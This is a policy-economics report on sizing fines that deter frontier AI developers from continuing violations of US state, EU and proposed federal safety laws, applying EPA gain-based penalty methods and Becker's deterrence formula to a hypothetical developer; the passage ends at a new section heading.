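# Designing penalties that deter AI developers from continuing safety violations

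## What AI developers must do and how they can be fined

Several laws now require companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to plan for catastrophic risks and to publish or report what they have done about them. A company that fails to do so can be fined. A penalty schedule is the rule that sets the size of the fine, based on facts such as the number, duration and seriousness of the violations or the size of the company.

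The choice of penalty schedule matters most for a continuing violation, which lasts until the developer corrects it. If the penalty for not publishing a legally required risk assessment is a single sum, the developer can pay it and leave the assessment unpublished, unless a court orders it to publish. A daily fine would keep adding to what the developer owes until it publishes.

A hypothetical developer has $20 billion in annual revenue and has spent $500 million on training compute (the arithmetic operations used to train a model). It releases a model without a required risk assessment and gains $2 million a day for 100 days. Its gain from noncompliance (the money it saved plus the extra profit it earned by not complying) is therefore $200 million. The authorities have a 50% chance of catching it. California's law allows a fine of at most $1 million per violation, which this developer earns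 back in half a day.

That $1 million is the largest fine the law allows, and a court may impose far less. Under the penalty clause in the California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026), the amount depends on how severe the violation is. A developer receives notice when an authority tells it that it is in violation. If it continues after notice, it can no longer plead ignorance. A law that imposes daily fines has to count the days from either the notice or the violation itself.

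Legislators can set fines in four ways. A per-incident fine is a single sum for each breach, however long it lasts. A daily penalty grows for as long as the violation continues; EU law calls one form of it a periodic penalty payment. A revenue-linked penalty is set or capped as a share of the company's revenue, which Europeans call turnover. A capability-linked penalty rises with how powerful the model is, or with a stand-in such as training compute.

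### The duties

California was the first American state to regulate frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and Illinois with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The three laws are similar. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, the more demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law.

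Their heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains models above a compute threshold and has more than $500 million in annual revenue. The hypothetical developer in this report easily meets both criteria. New York originally defined the term by compute and switched to California's revenue test in a 2026 amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

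Such a company must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks. In California, the framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the company's internal use of its models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. California can fine a company for breaching its own framework, so the commitments the company chooses to include are legally binding. A company can therefore reduce its risk of being fined by writing a vague framework, which contains less to breach.

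Before releasing a new or modified model, a developer must publish a transparency report. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says the report must include the model's capabilities, its intended uses and restrictions, and the results of catastrophic risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The invented developer's report omits the assessment results, and if its framework promised an assessment before release, the developer has violated the framework too.

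A California developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the other two laws by requiring developers to retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The stated purpose of *California SB 53* (2025) is greater transparency, so most of the duties it enforces with fines require developers to produce an accurate document and deliver it to the right reader by a deadline. The law contains no general fine for releasing a dangerous model.

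The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses the same risks differently. Its strictest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the model secure. The Act itself does not require a published safety framework or a yearly compliance audit. Companies may, however, sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply. Signatories agree to write and follow a safety and security framework and to send the regulator a report on each covered model. The invented developer would breach the European law more directly than the Californian one, because the Act itself requires developers to assess the risk.

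### Breaches that end and breaches that last

Some violations are over before anyone can act on them. A California developer that reports an incident on day 20, five days late, has broken the law, but there is no ongoing violation for a fine to stop. A fine can still punish the delay and discourage future ones. The same is true when a developer publishes a framework three weeks late, or hires an auditor in March who should have started in January.

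Failing to publish an assessment, by contrast, is a continuing violation. Every day that the model stays on the market without one, users and regulators lack information they are legally entitled to, and the developer can end the breach whenever it chooses. Never reporting an incident and never carrying out a required audit are also continuing violations. The same duty can produce either kind of violation, since an overdue report is a continuing violation until the developer files it and a finished one afterwards.

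Duties tied to the moment of release are harder to classify as one-time or continuing. A defence lawyer could say that a developer breaches "assess before release" only once, on release day. A prosecutor could answer that the breach lasts as long as the model is available without an assessment. A clause that fines developers for "each day during which a violation continues" does not resolve this, because somebody still has to decide whether the violation continues. Wording the duty as a continuing condition (no model may remain available without a published assessment) would leave much less room for the argument.

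### Who enforces the laws, and from what date

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers and covers a missing or non-compliant document, a false or misleading statement, an unreported incident and a breach of the developer's own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act and enforce some provisions, while the Attorney General enforces others, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The office can also make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so New York could specify details that California's statute leaves to the courts. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained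 that the original bill imposed broad obligations that were not specific enough, and the amendments described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) brought it into line with California's law.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the disclosure and whistleblower provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, and that the framework requirement and the audit requirement, which sets Illinois apart, take effect on 1 January 2028.

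In Europe, the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under the Act as adopted, developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine them began on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's "Digital Omnibus" proposal of November 2025, which lawmakers negotiated during 2026, would postpone the duties for "high-risk" AI systems in areas such as hiring and credit. As proposed, it did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models, but anyone applying these dates to a real case should check them against the amended text.

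In December 2026, California is the only one of the three states that can fine a developer under its frontier law. If the hypothetical developer released its model on 5 December, the New York law would take effect on the 28th day of the breach. Whether New York could then take action depends on whether the duty concerns a single act or an ongoing condition. A duty to report before release arguably would not cover a release that happened before the law took effect, but a duty to have a framework in place would apply from that day.

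### Federal law in December 2026

Congress has not passed a frontier safety law, and existing federal measures are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. A company that breaks one of these commitments has not committed a violation that can be fined.

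The bills in Congress contain daily penalties, which the state laws lack, and could displace those laws altogether (preemption).

The first substantial text was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Its civil penalties are in sections 111 and 112, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, while Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports $1 million per violation. The maximum for one 100-day violation would be $100 million under the first account and $1 million under the second. The daily penalty looks more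 likely, because Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's penalty structure differs from the states', and the sponsors' next bill imposed daily penalties.

The draft would also have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. Reports also conflict on what would happen to the state frontier laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the draft as moving them to the federal level, whereas the Washington Examiner wrote that the California and Illinois laws would survive. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) gave as examples of displaced laws a California statute on training-data summaries and part of another on watermarking, neither of which is a frontier safety law.

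The same sponsors then introduced a narrower bill with much clearer wording, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and require much the same frameworks, reports and audits as the states do. It also reuses the term "large frontier developer" but redefines it as a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also have to retain a federally licensed assessor to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

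The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains four civil penalties:

| Violation | Who can face the penalty | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the framework, reporting or audit duties | Frontier developers, for the duties that apply to them | Up to $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation |
| No current disclosure statement on file, false information in it, or a late fee | Large frontier developers | $10,000 for each day |
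| Breach of the duties on independent assessment | Very large frontier developers | Up to $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation |
| Breach of an emergency order | Anyone the order binds | Up to $10 million per violation, with each day a separate violation |

The ordinary maximum penalty of $1 million recovers at most half of the $2 million that the hypothetical developer gains from each day of a single violation. The $10,000 charge for operating without registering is 0.5% of the daily gain. Only the penalty for defying an emergency order exceeds the daily gain, at five times the amount. Neither of the $1 million clauses requires notice before days of violation begin to count.

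The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order expires after at most 45 days and a final order after 90, though the Secretary can renew a final order based on new findings. These time limits cap the fine at $900 million for a single violation that lasts for all of one 90-day order. Willful violators could also be imprisoned for up to ten years.

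A very large developer could be fined for failing to hire the assessor, give it access or describe in writing how it will respond to recommended fixes. The penalty clause contains no separate fine for declining to make those fixes, although the Under Secretary's rules might make some of them mandatory. An assessor that sees an imminent catastrophic risk must also refer the case for a possible emergency order.

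The US Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction ordering a developer to comply with either the transparency or the assessment duties. This would address the problem of developers paying fines and continuing their violations more directly than fines do. State attorneys general who opt in to the federal scheme could bring the same suits, but a federal case over the same violations would block or pause theirs.

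Section 9 of the bill bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for third-party audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. States could argue that the word "new" exempts existing obligations, though the summary suggests otherwise. The bill would let states keep their generally applicable laws, their rules on how people and businesses use AI, protections for minors, and control over their own purchasing. The ban has no end date, unlike the one in the June draft.

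The bill would replace three sets of state duties, whose fines do not expressly grow by the day, with one federal set whose fines do, which is an advantage for deterring continuing violations. But Section 9, which would end the state duties, has no delayed start, while developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Read literally, the bill would leave developers with no state or federal framework and audit duties during that time.

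By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A Senate proposal, S. 2938, would impose a $1 million daily fine.

Two more House plans appeared on 19 November 2026. Trahan issued a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text still to follow, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the outline of a separate bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). How a court would count days and which state laws the bills would override depend on statutory wording, so neither the summary nor the outline settles these questions. The July text remains the most reliable guide to what the FRONTIER Act's sponsors intend. That bill will lapse if it has not become law when the current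 Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

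## Working out how large a penalty must be

A fine deters a violation if the developer expects to lose more from the fine than it gains by breaking the rule. An authority setting the fine therefore has to estimate the gain and the chance that the developer will pay. Both can grow each day the violation continues.

### The costs a violator saves

Pollution law offers a well-tested way to estimate the gain. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has based civil penalties on the violator's gain since 1978, and its staff have calculated that gain since 1984 with a computer model called BEN, short for "benefit". EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models* lists a 2024 version. Staff need only a few facts to run BEN: when the violation began, when the violator complied, what compliance cost and when the violator will pay the penalty.

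BEN treats delayed costs and avoided costs differently. A factory that installs a required filter five years late still pays for the filter, so that cost is delayed, and the factory has the use of the money for those five years. It never pays for the labour and electricity the filter would have needed in the meantime, so those costs are avoided. Similarly, an AI developer delays the cost of a required risk assessment if it carries out the assessment 100 days late, and avoids the cost if it retires the model without ever assessing it.

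The calculation compares two histories of the same company, one in which it complied on time and one in which it complied late. For each history, BEN lists the payments the company would make and adjusts them for inflation. It then subtracts the tax relief, because companies can deduct compliance costs from their taxable income and so save less than the full price by not complying. BEN next converts each payment into its value on the day the violation began, since money in hand can earn a return. The difference between the two totals is the company's gain as of that day. BEN then adds a return on the gain up to the day the company pays the penalty.

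In a worked example the EPA published in the Federal Register (2005), a company delays a $10 million equipment purchase by one year. The example assumes a 40% tax rate, 1.8% inflation and a 10% cost of capital (the return the company's lenders and shareholders expect). The delay gains the company $519,767, about 5% of the purchase price. If it pays the penalty a year later, the amount calculated with BEN, the EPA's model for estimating such gains, is $571,744, which is the original gain plus 10%.

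Some critics wanted the EPA to add only the interest on short-term government debt, 2.6% in the example. The penalty would then be $533,281, which was worth $484,801 to the company when it decided to delay. The company would keep $34,966 of its gain. The notice gives this amount as $48,480, which does not match its other figures. The EPA refused, arguing that no company finances itself at the government's rate. The same arithmetic applies to any fine that a developer can delay by litigating. At a 10% cost of capital, a $400 million fine paid after three years has a present value of about $300 million, unless the court adds interest.

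BEN would count only a small part of the invented AI developer's $200 million gain. Suppose the missing assessment would have cost $10 million and the developer pays tax at 25%. Delaying the assessment by 100 days saves the developer about $190,000, and never doing it saves $7.5 million, which is less than 4% of the gain. The rest is profit from having the model on the market.

### The profit from being first

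The EPA calls profit beyond the saved costs "illegal competitive advantage". When it invited comments on BEN in the Federal Register (1996), it also asked how to measure this profit. Most commenters thought no general computer model could do it, and the EPA agreed. BEN works because it assumes that the company's revenue would have been the same with or without the violation, so that only costs differ. If the violation brings in sales, somebody has to work out what the company would have sold had it complied.

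An EPA white paper of 2003 described four such situations. The violator may gain market share, sell a prohibited product, start building or operating before it has approval, or run at a higher capacity than it should. The agency asked a panel of outside economists to review the paper. In the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Advisory of the Illegal Competitive Advantage (ICA) Economic Benefit (EB) Advisory Panel* (2005), the panel found both the term "illegal competitive advantage" and the four categories unhelpful. It proposed asking in every case how much the company's profit rose because it did not comply.

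The panel also warned against carelessly adding saved costs to extra profit. A factory that skips pollution controls can produce each unit more cheaply, so it produces more. Multiplying the saving per unit by this larger output overstates the gain, because it includes units that a compliant factory would not have made. But if the company could not lawfully have made the sales at all, the gain should include the profit on those sales.

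Releasing a model before completing a required assessment most resembles operating before approval. The panel compared such early sales to sales of an illegal product and noted that their effect can outlast the head start. If a company opens six months early in a market that takes a year to fill, its sales stay higher until a lawful entrant would have filled the market. Customers may also stay loyal, and the company may learn from experience sooner than its rivals. The panel excluded permanent changes in market share, which it thought too speculative to survive scrutiny.

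The EPA has never turned this into a formula. Shortly before the panel published its advice, the agency announced in the Federal Register that it would keep judging such cases one by one. NEWMOA's training slides for state officials, *EcBen and BEN Model 2021* (2022), still list "wrongful profits" as a benefit that BEN does not calculate.

Anthropic's finances suggest how large these profits could be. The company, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). That is about $183 million a day. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the quarter. At that margin, a new model that raised sales by a tenth would add about $2 million a day in profit, the same as the invented developer's gain. Releasing the model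 ten days early would earn enough extra profit to pay for a $20 million testing programme.

Revenue is also growing quickly. Anthropic's run rate, which projects a year's revenue from recent sales, had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). By 31 October it had reached about $81 billion, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Daily revenue had therefore risen by more than $40 million in three months. Mowshowitz blames the company's relatively weak third quarter partly on customers' dislike of some recent Claude models and on a strong rival from OpenAI. If that is right, customers move between developers within months, so a few weeks' lead is worth a lot but would not last long.

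These figures cover a whole company, so they don't show how much one release earned. The 11% margin is an average, and extra sales of a finished model may earn more or less. Growth may also slow, as the company warned in the filing described in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026). Still, testing would have to be extraordinarily expensive for its cost to matter more than the release date.

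The gain from noncompliance is the profit the developer made during the time compliance would have kept the model off the market. If the assessment takes 20 days, a compliant developer loses 20 days of profit, or $40 million at this developer's rate. The example's $200 million assumes that compliance would have kept the model off the market for all 100 days. An authority that claims the full profit in a real case should expect the developer to argue that it could have finished the assessment much sooner.

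A penalty can be based on the gain the developer expected or the gain it made. The Board's panel imagined a company that illegally builds on a wetland and then fails. The company gains nothing, although it broke the law to make money. The panel could not agree on a general rule. For deterrence, the expected gain seems the better measure, because companies weigh it when deciding whether to comply. The panel suggested looking for the expected gain in the business plan that persuaded the company's directors. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be the sales forecast for the launch.

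### From the gain to the fine

A company that is caught and fined only the amount it gained is no worse off than if it had complied. The EPA therefore adds a "gravity" component, which reflects the seriousness of the violation, so that the violator ends up worse off. But some violators are never caught and keep the full gain.

The economist Gary Becker built the chance of escape into the theory of punishment. In the model of Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, offenders weigh what they gain against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. For a company that cares only about money, the condition for deterrence is:

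**p × F > G, or F > G ÷ p**

A fine F deters a violation only if pF exceeds G, where G is the developer's gain and p is the chance that it has to pay the fine. If a developer gains $200 million and has a 50% chance of paying, the fine must exceed $400 million. A $200 million fine would have an expected cost of only $100 million, so the developer would still expect to gain $100 million from the violation. The EPA Science Advisory Board criticised the EPA's penalty policy for leaving out p.

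In this model, a government can inspect less and keep deterrence constant by raising the fine. This saves money, because inspectors need salaries and a larger fine costs the government almost nothing. But the required fine grows quickly as detection becomes rarer. If the hypothetical developer had a 1% chance of paying, its fine would have to exceed $20 billion, a full year's revenue.

### Gain or harm

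Becker's own formula for the best fine uses the harm to others, H, in place of the gain: F = H ÷ p. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2007), a survey of the field, centres on the same formula. A company facing this fine will break a safety rule only when its gain exceeds the harm. Economists regard such a violation as efficient because society as a whole is better off.

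The Board's panel illustrated the difference between gain-based and harm-based fines with a company that fails to install a $100 safety valve and spills 10,000 gallons of oil. A fine based on the $100 it saved would be far too small. But if the gain is large and the harm slight, a company will pay a harm-based fine and continue the violation, which is a problem if the legislature wants everyone to comply. The panel concluded that authorities should base fines on harm when the aim is to balance costs and benefits, and on gain when the aim is to stop every violation.

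The penalty for failing to publish a risk assessment should aim to stop every violation. Legislators have already decided that every large frontier developer should publish one, and none of the state laws lets a developer buy an exemption. The EPA made a similar argument when a commenter proposed charging violators either their gain or the harm, whichever was smaller. It replied that the government should consider social costs when it writes a rule, and that the proposal would reward companies for breaking rules whenever their gain exceeded the measurable damage.

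Harm matters more when a violation saves little and risks a great deal, such as skipping a cheap security check that would have stopped thieves from copying a dangerous model. The panel advised that fines for breaking safety rules should reflect the expected harm, whether or not an accident happens, because otherwise a reckless company that got lucky would pay nothing.

Harm-based fines are also less sensitive to some errors, as Polinsky and Shavell showed in 1994. Suppose the invented developer's violation adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $500 million, and the right harm-based fine is $1 billion. If the authority underestimates the harm by half, the fine falls to $500 million and its expected cost to $250 million, which still exceeds the $200 million gain. But if the authority bases the fine on the gain and underestimates that gain by just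 10%, the expected cost is $180 million, so the violation is still profitable.

This advantage disappears when estimates of harm vary as widely as they do for advanced AI. An authority that put the chance of disaster at one in ten thousand would set a fine of $100 million, and the developer would go ahead because the expected cost would be only $50 million. The US Sentencing Commission's rules for convicted organisations use the larger of gain and harm, and let a court use one when the other is hard to estimate. This approach seems sensible for AI safety violations. The minimum fine would be the gain divided by the chance that the developer has to pay, and the fine would be higher when an authority can show that the expected harm is greater.

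### Estimating the chance of paying

The p in the formula is the chance that the developer pays the penalty, which can be far lower than the chance that someone notices the violation. Anyone can see that a developer has not published a required document, but in California the Attorney General must then sue and win. If the chance of noticing is 90%, the chance of a lawsuit 60% and the chance of winning 80%, then p is about 43%. Pollution law has the same problem. Many factories report their own excess discharges, but the Board's panel pointed out that agencies lack the resources to pursue many of these violations.

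Researchers in other fields have estimated p, the chance that a violation is caught. One method uses how long violations continue before authorities catch them. The panel cited a 1991 study by Nash that applied this method to Federal Trade Commission fraud cases and found a multiplier of about four, which implies about a 25% chance of being caught. At that rate, the hypothetical developer's fine would have to exceed $800 million.

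Another method, capture–recapture, comes from biologists who count wild animals, and it needs two independent ways of finding violations. If inspectors find 20 violations, whistleblowers find 15 and 10 appear on both lists, then the whistleblowers found half of the inspectors' violations. If they also found half of those the inspectors missed, there are about 30 violations in all. Researchers using this method put the chance of discovering a large oil spill at 87%. The Coast Guard could trace about 70% of discovered spills to their source, so the overall chance of discovering a large spill and tracing it was about 60%.

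AI regulators do not yet have enough cases to use either method. The panel thought rough figures for a few broad types of violation would be enough, and that using the same figure for every case of a type would look less arbitrary than guessing case by case. A regulator could assign a high p to missing public documents and a low p to concealed incidents and false test results.

The formula also supports a discount for companies that confess. The EPA lets violators who promptly report and fix a violation pay only the gain, because their p is effectively one. On those terms, the invented developer would pay $200 million for certain if it confessed, compared with a 50% chance of paying $400 million if it hid the violation. The expected payment is the same, so the discount does not make breaking the rule more attractive.

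### Adding time

So far the formula treats the violation as a single decision, but a developer with an ongoing violation decides every day whether to stop. For the hypothetical developer, one more day of violation is worth g = $2 million. The fine deters the developer from continuing only if another day of violation raises the expected penalty by more than $2 million.

In the first case, the chance of being caught is 50% however long the violation lasts. A flat $1 million fine then has an expected cost of $500,000, a quarter of one day's gain. A flat fine of more than $400 million would deter the developer from starting a 100-day violation. But once the violation had begun, even that fine would give the developer no reason to stop, because continuing would raise neither the fine nor the chance of paying it.

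A daily fine rises as the violation continues. If the fine runs from the first day of the violation, the expected fine for each day is p times the daily rate, so the rate must exceed g ÷ p, or $4 million. Once the developer has received notice, it can no longer escape detection. If it is certain to pay for every further day, the rate need only exceed g, or $2 million. If it believes it has a 30% chance of winning in court, the rate must exceed about $2.9 million.

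A daily fine that starts only when the developer receives notice doesn't penalize earlier days of violation. If notice arrives on day 40, the developer has already earned $80 million that the fine won't recover. It would therefore be rational to violate the rule until notice arrives and comply the next day.

The results change if a longer violation is more likely to be detected. Assume that each extra day adds half a percentage point to the chance of being caught, so that it reaches 50% on day 100. A flat fine now gives a developer some reason to stop sooner, because each extra day adds 0.5% of the fine to the expected penalty. To outweigh $2 million a day, the fine must exceed $400 million. With California's $1 million maximum, an extra day adds only $5,000 to the expected penalty, 1/400 of the amount needed.

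Under this assumption, a daily fine of $4 million is much weaker against short violations than against long ones:

| Length of violation | Gain | Chance of being caught | Expected penalty at $4 million a day | Expected penalty with a flat $400 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $20 million | 5% | $2 million | $20 million |
| 50 days | $100 million | 25% | $50 million | $100 million |
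| 100 days | $200 million | 50% | $200 million | $200 million |

With a fine of $4 million a day, the developer does best to violate the rule for 50 days and then stop, for an expected profit of $50 million. A flat fine of $400 million cancels the expected gain however long the violation lasts, and a larger one produces an expected loss. After notice, the developer already owes the flat fine, so only a daily fine gives it a reason to stop. If detection becomes more likely with time, a penalty schedule therefore needs a large fixed sum for the period before notice and more than $2 million a day afterwards.

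The right assumption depends on the violation. A missing public document is as visible on day 1 as on day 100, so the chance of being caught probably depends more on the authority's willingness to act than on how long the violation has lasted. An unreported incident is more likely to come out as the months pass and more employees hear about it.

All these figures depend on simplifying assumptions:

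- The $2 million is profit after tax, the same every day, and the developer cannot deduct the fine. If the $2 million were profit before a 25% tax, every threshold would fall by a quarter.
- The only way to comply is to withdraw the model. If the developer could finish the assessment while still selling, stopping the violation would cost it much less than $2 million a day, and a smaller fine would be enough.
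- The developer loses nothing but the fine. If customers or investors would also punish it, the fine can be lower.
- It pays in full and without delay. Appeals, settlements and caps all push the required fine up.
- It knows p and is indifferent to risk. A cautious company would respond to a smaller fine, and one that thinks it will never be caught would need a larger one.

### When developers race each other

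The invented developer gains the same amount whatever its competitors do. In a race, the gain also includes a better chance of winning. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts modelled this in *To Regulate or Not* (2020). Developers in their model either take safety precautions or skip them and move s times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize, and developers that finish together share it. A developer that skipped precautions loses everything with probability r, the risk of disaster.

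When the race is short and the prize is much larger than everyday earnings, two thresholds determine the results. Two careful developers each expect half the prize. Two careless ones also each expect half, but they get it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − r. Developers are therefore better off all being careful than all being careless if r is above 1 − 1/s. But a careless developer always finishes before a careful one, so careful behaviour spreads among competing developers only if r is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3s).

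If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Penalties help between these thresholds, where developers would all do better by being careful but competition pushes them to be careless. Above 78%, the danger to developers is enough to make them careful. Below 33%, carelessness is the better outcome in the model, and penalties only slow progress. This last result is somewhat doubtful because the model includes the developer's loss of its prize in a disaster but leaves out harm to the public. Including that harm makes penalties worthwhile at much lower risks.

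In the model, rivals' good behaviour does not remove a developer's temptation to skip precautions. Leaving aside the risk of disaster, skipping them raises the developer's expected share of the prize from half to all against a careful rival and from nothing to half against a careless one, so the gain is half the prize either way.

A penalty schedule that leaves out the prize will therefore set fines too low. Suppose that the hypothetical developer's head start also raises its chance of winning a market position worth $10 billion by five percentage points. That adds $500 million to its expected gain, so the fine must exceed $1.4 billion instead of $400 million. An authority would find the extra $500 million very hard to prove, for the same reason that the EPA's advisers distrusted claims about permanent market share.

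The same four researchers tested sanctions in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* in 2021. Their sanction slows the careless developer down, so it is more like a suspension order than a fine. It made development safer in some conditions, but it held back useful innovation when the risk was low. Rewards for careful developers did not have that drawback.

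*Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022) models developers who can choose whether to make a binding promise to be careful, and who are punished only if they break it. In the model, this works better than punishing all risky behaviour. California similarly fines companies for breaching safety frameworks they wrote themselves, but it requires large developers to have a framework, whereas developers in the model can decline to promise anything.

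Later work adds regulators and users to the model. In the 2025 paper *Do LLMs Trust AI Regulation?*, Buscemi, Han and colleagues had language models play developers, regulators and users. The language models were less trusting and less cooperative than the theory predicted, and the results varied between them. None of these papers estimates a fine in dollars. They are much more useful for showing when competition makes a penalty necessary than for setting its size.

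### Where the formula breaks down

**Harm larger than the company's assets.** A company cannot pay more than it owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell showed that companies unable to pay for all the harm they might cause will take too little care and engage in too much risky activity. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets runs a one-in-ten-thousand risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so society would want the developer to spend up to that much to remove the risk. But the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so its expected loss is $5 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that.

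AI developers acknowledge risks on this scale. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic told prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, but that would not cover a trillion-dollar disaster. It also had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, according to EconoTimes, so victims would compete with many suppliers for whatever was left.

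This is a strong reason to fine a developer for a missing assessment instead of waiting for the disaster. If the expected harm is $100 million and the developer has a 50% chance of having to pay, the fine should be $200 million. That is 1% of the hypothetical developer's annual revenue, so it could pay the fine, whereas it could never pay the trillion dollars.

**Larger violations need larger penalties.** George Stigler wrote in 1970 that if a thief will lose a hand for stealing $5, he may as well steal $5,000. Penalties for smaller violations have to be low enough that an offender always has more to lose by going further. Economists call this marginal deterrence, and Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* treats it as an extension of the basic theory. Mookherjee and Png modelled it formally in 1994 for an authority that monitors minor and serious offences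 at the same rate. Such an authority cannot make serious offences riskier by monitoring them more closely, so it has to set higher penalties for them.

California's $1 million maximum leaves courts little room to match fines to violations. A developer that publishes invented test results faces the same maximum as one that publishes nothing. Under the formula, the fine for invented results should be much larger, because they do more harm and are harder to detect.

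Large fines also give developers a stronger incentive to hide violations. With a $400 million fine, each percentage point the developer cuts from its chance of being caught reduces its expected penalty by $4 million. A schedule with fines that high needs a separate, heavier penalty for concealment.

A developer knows whether it has published an assessment, but it may not know whether a court will find the assessment adequate. Craswell and Calfee's 1986 article *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* found that this kind of uncertainty can lead some companies to do too little, since they may go unpunished, and others to do more than the law intends, since each extra precaution lowers their chance of being found at fault.

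Facing a possible $400 million fine, a developer would pay up to $4 million for paperwork that lowered its chance of a finding by one percentage point, even if the paperwork made nobody safer. The developer might also delay useful models. Setting the fine by dividing the gain by p therefore suits clear duties, such as publishing a document by a deadline. Where it is disputed whether a developer has done enough, an authority could first give notice of what is wrong and then charge a daily fine if the developer does not fix it. The developer would know exactly what it had to do, and the daily fine would only need to exceed what it gained each day by not fixing the problem.

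**Managers' share of the fine.** The formula treats the company as one person, but the people who choose the release date do not pay most of the fine. Suppose an executive owns 0.1% of the invented developer and will receive a $5 million bonus if the model ships on time. The company's expected fine is $200 million, and the executive's share of that is $200,000. A fine above $400 million makes the violation unprofitable for shareholders, but the executive still gains far more from the bonus than they lose from the fine. The executive may also have left by the time a court decides the case.

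Shareholders can correct this by tying bonuses to compliance, but only if they have enough control. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Founders with large stakes bear a real part of any fine, so the problem is probably worse among the salaried managers below them. Raising the company's fine is an inefficient way to deter those managers. The fine would have to be $10 billion for the executive in the example to lose an expected $5 million. Taking back $5 million in bonus pay would have the same effect if the company were certain to do it.

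## Fines per violation: deciding what counts as one

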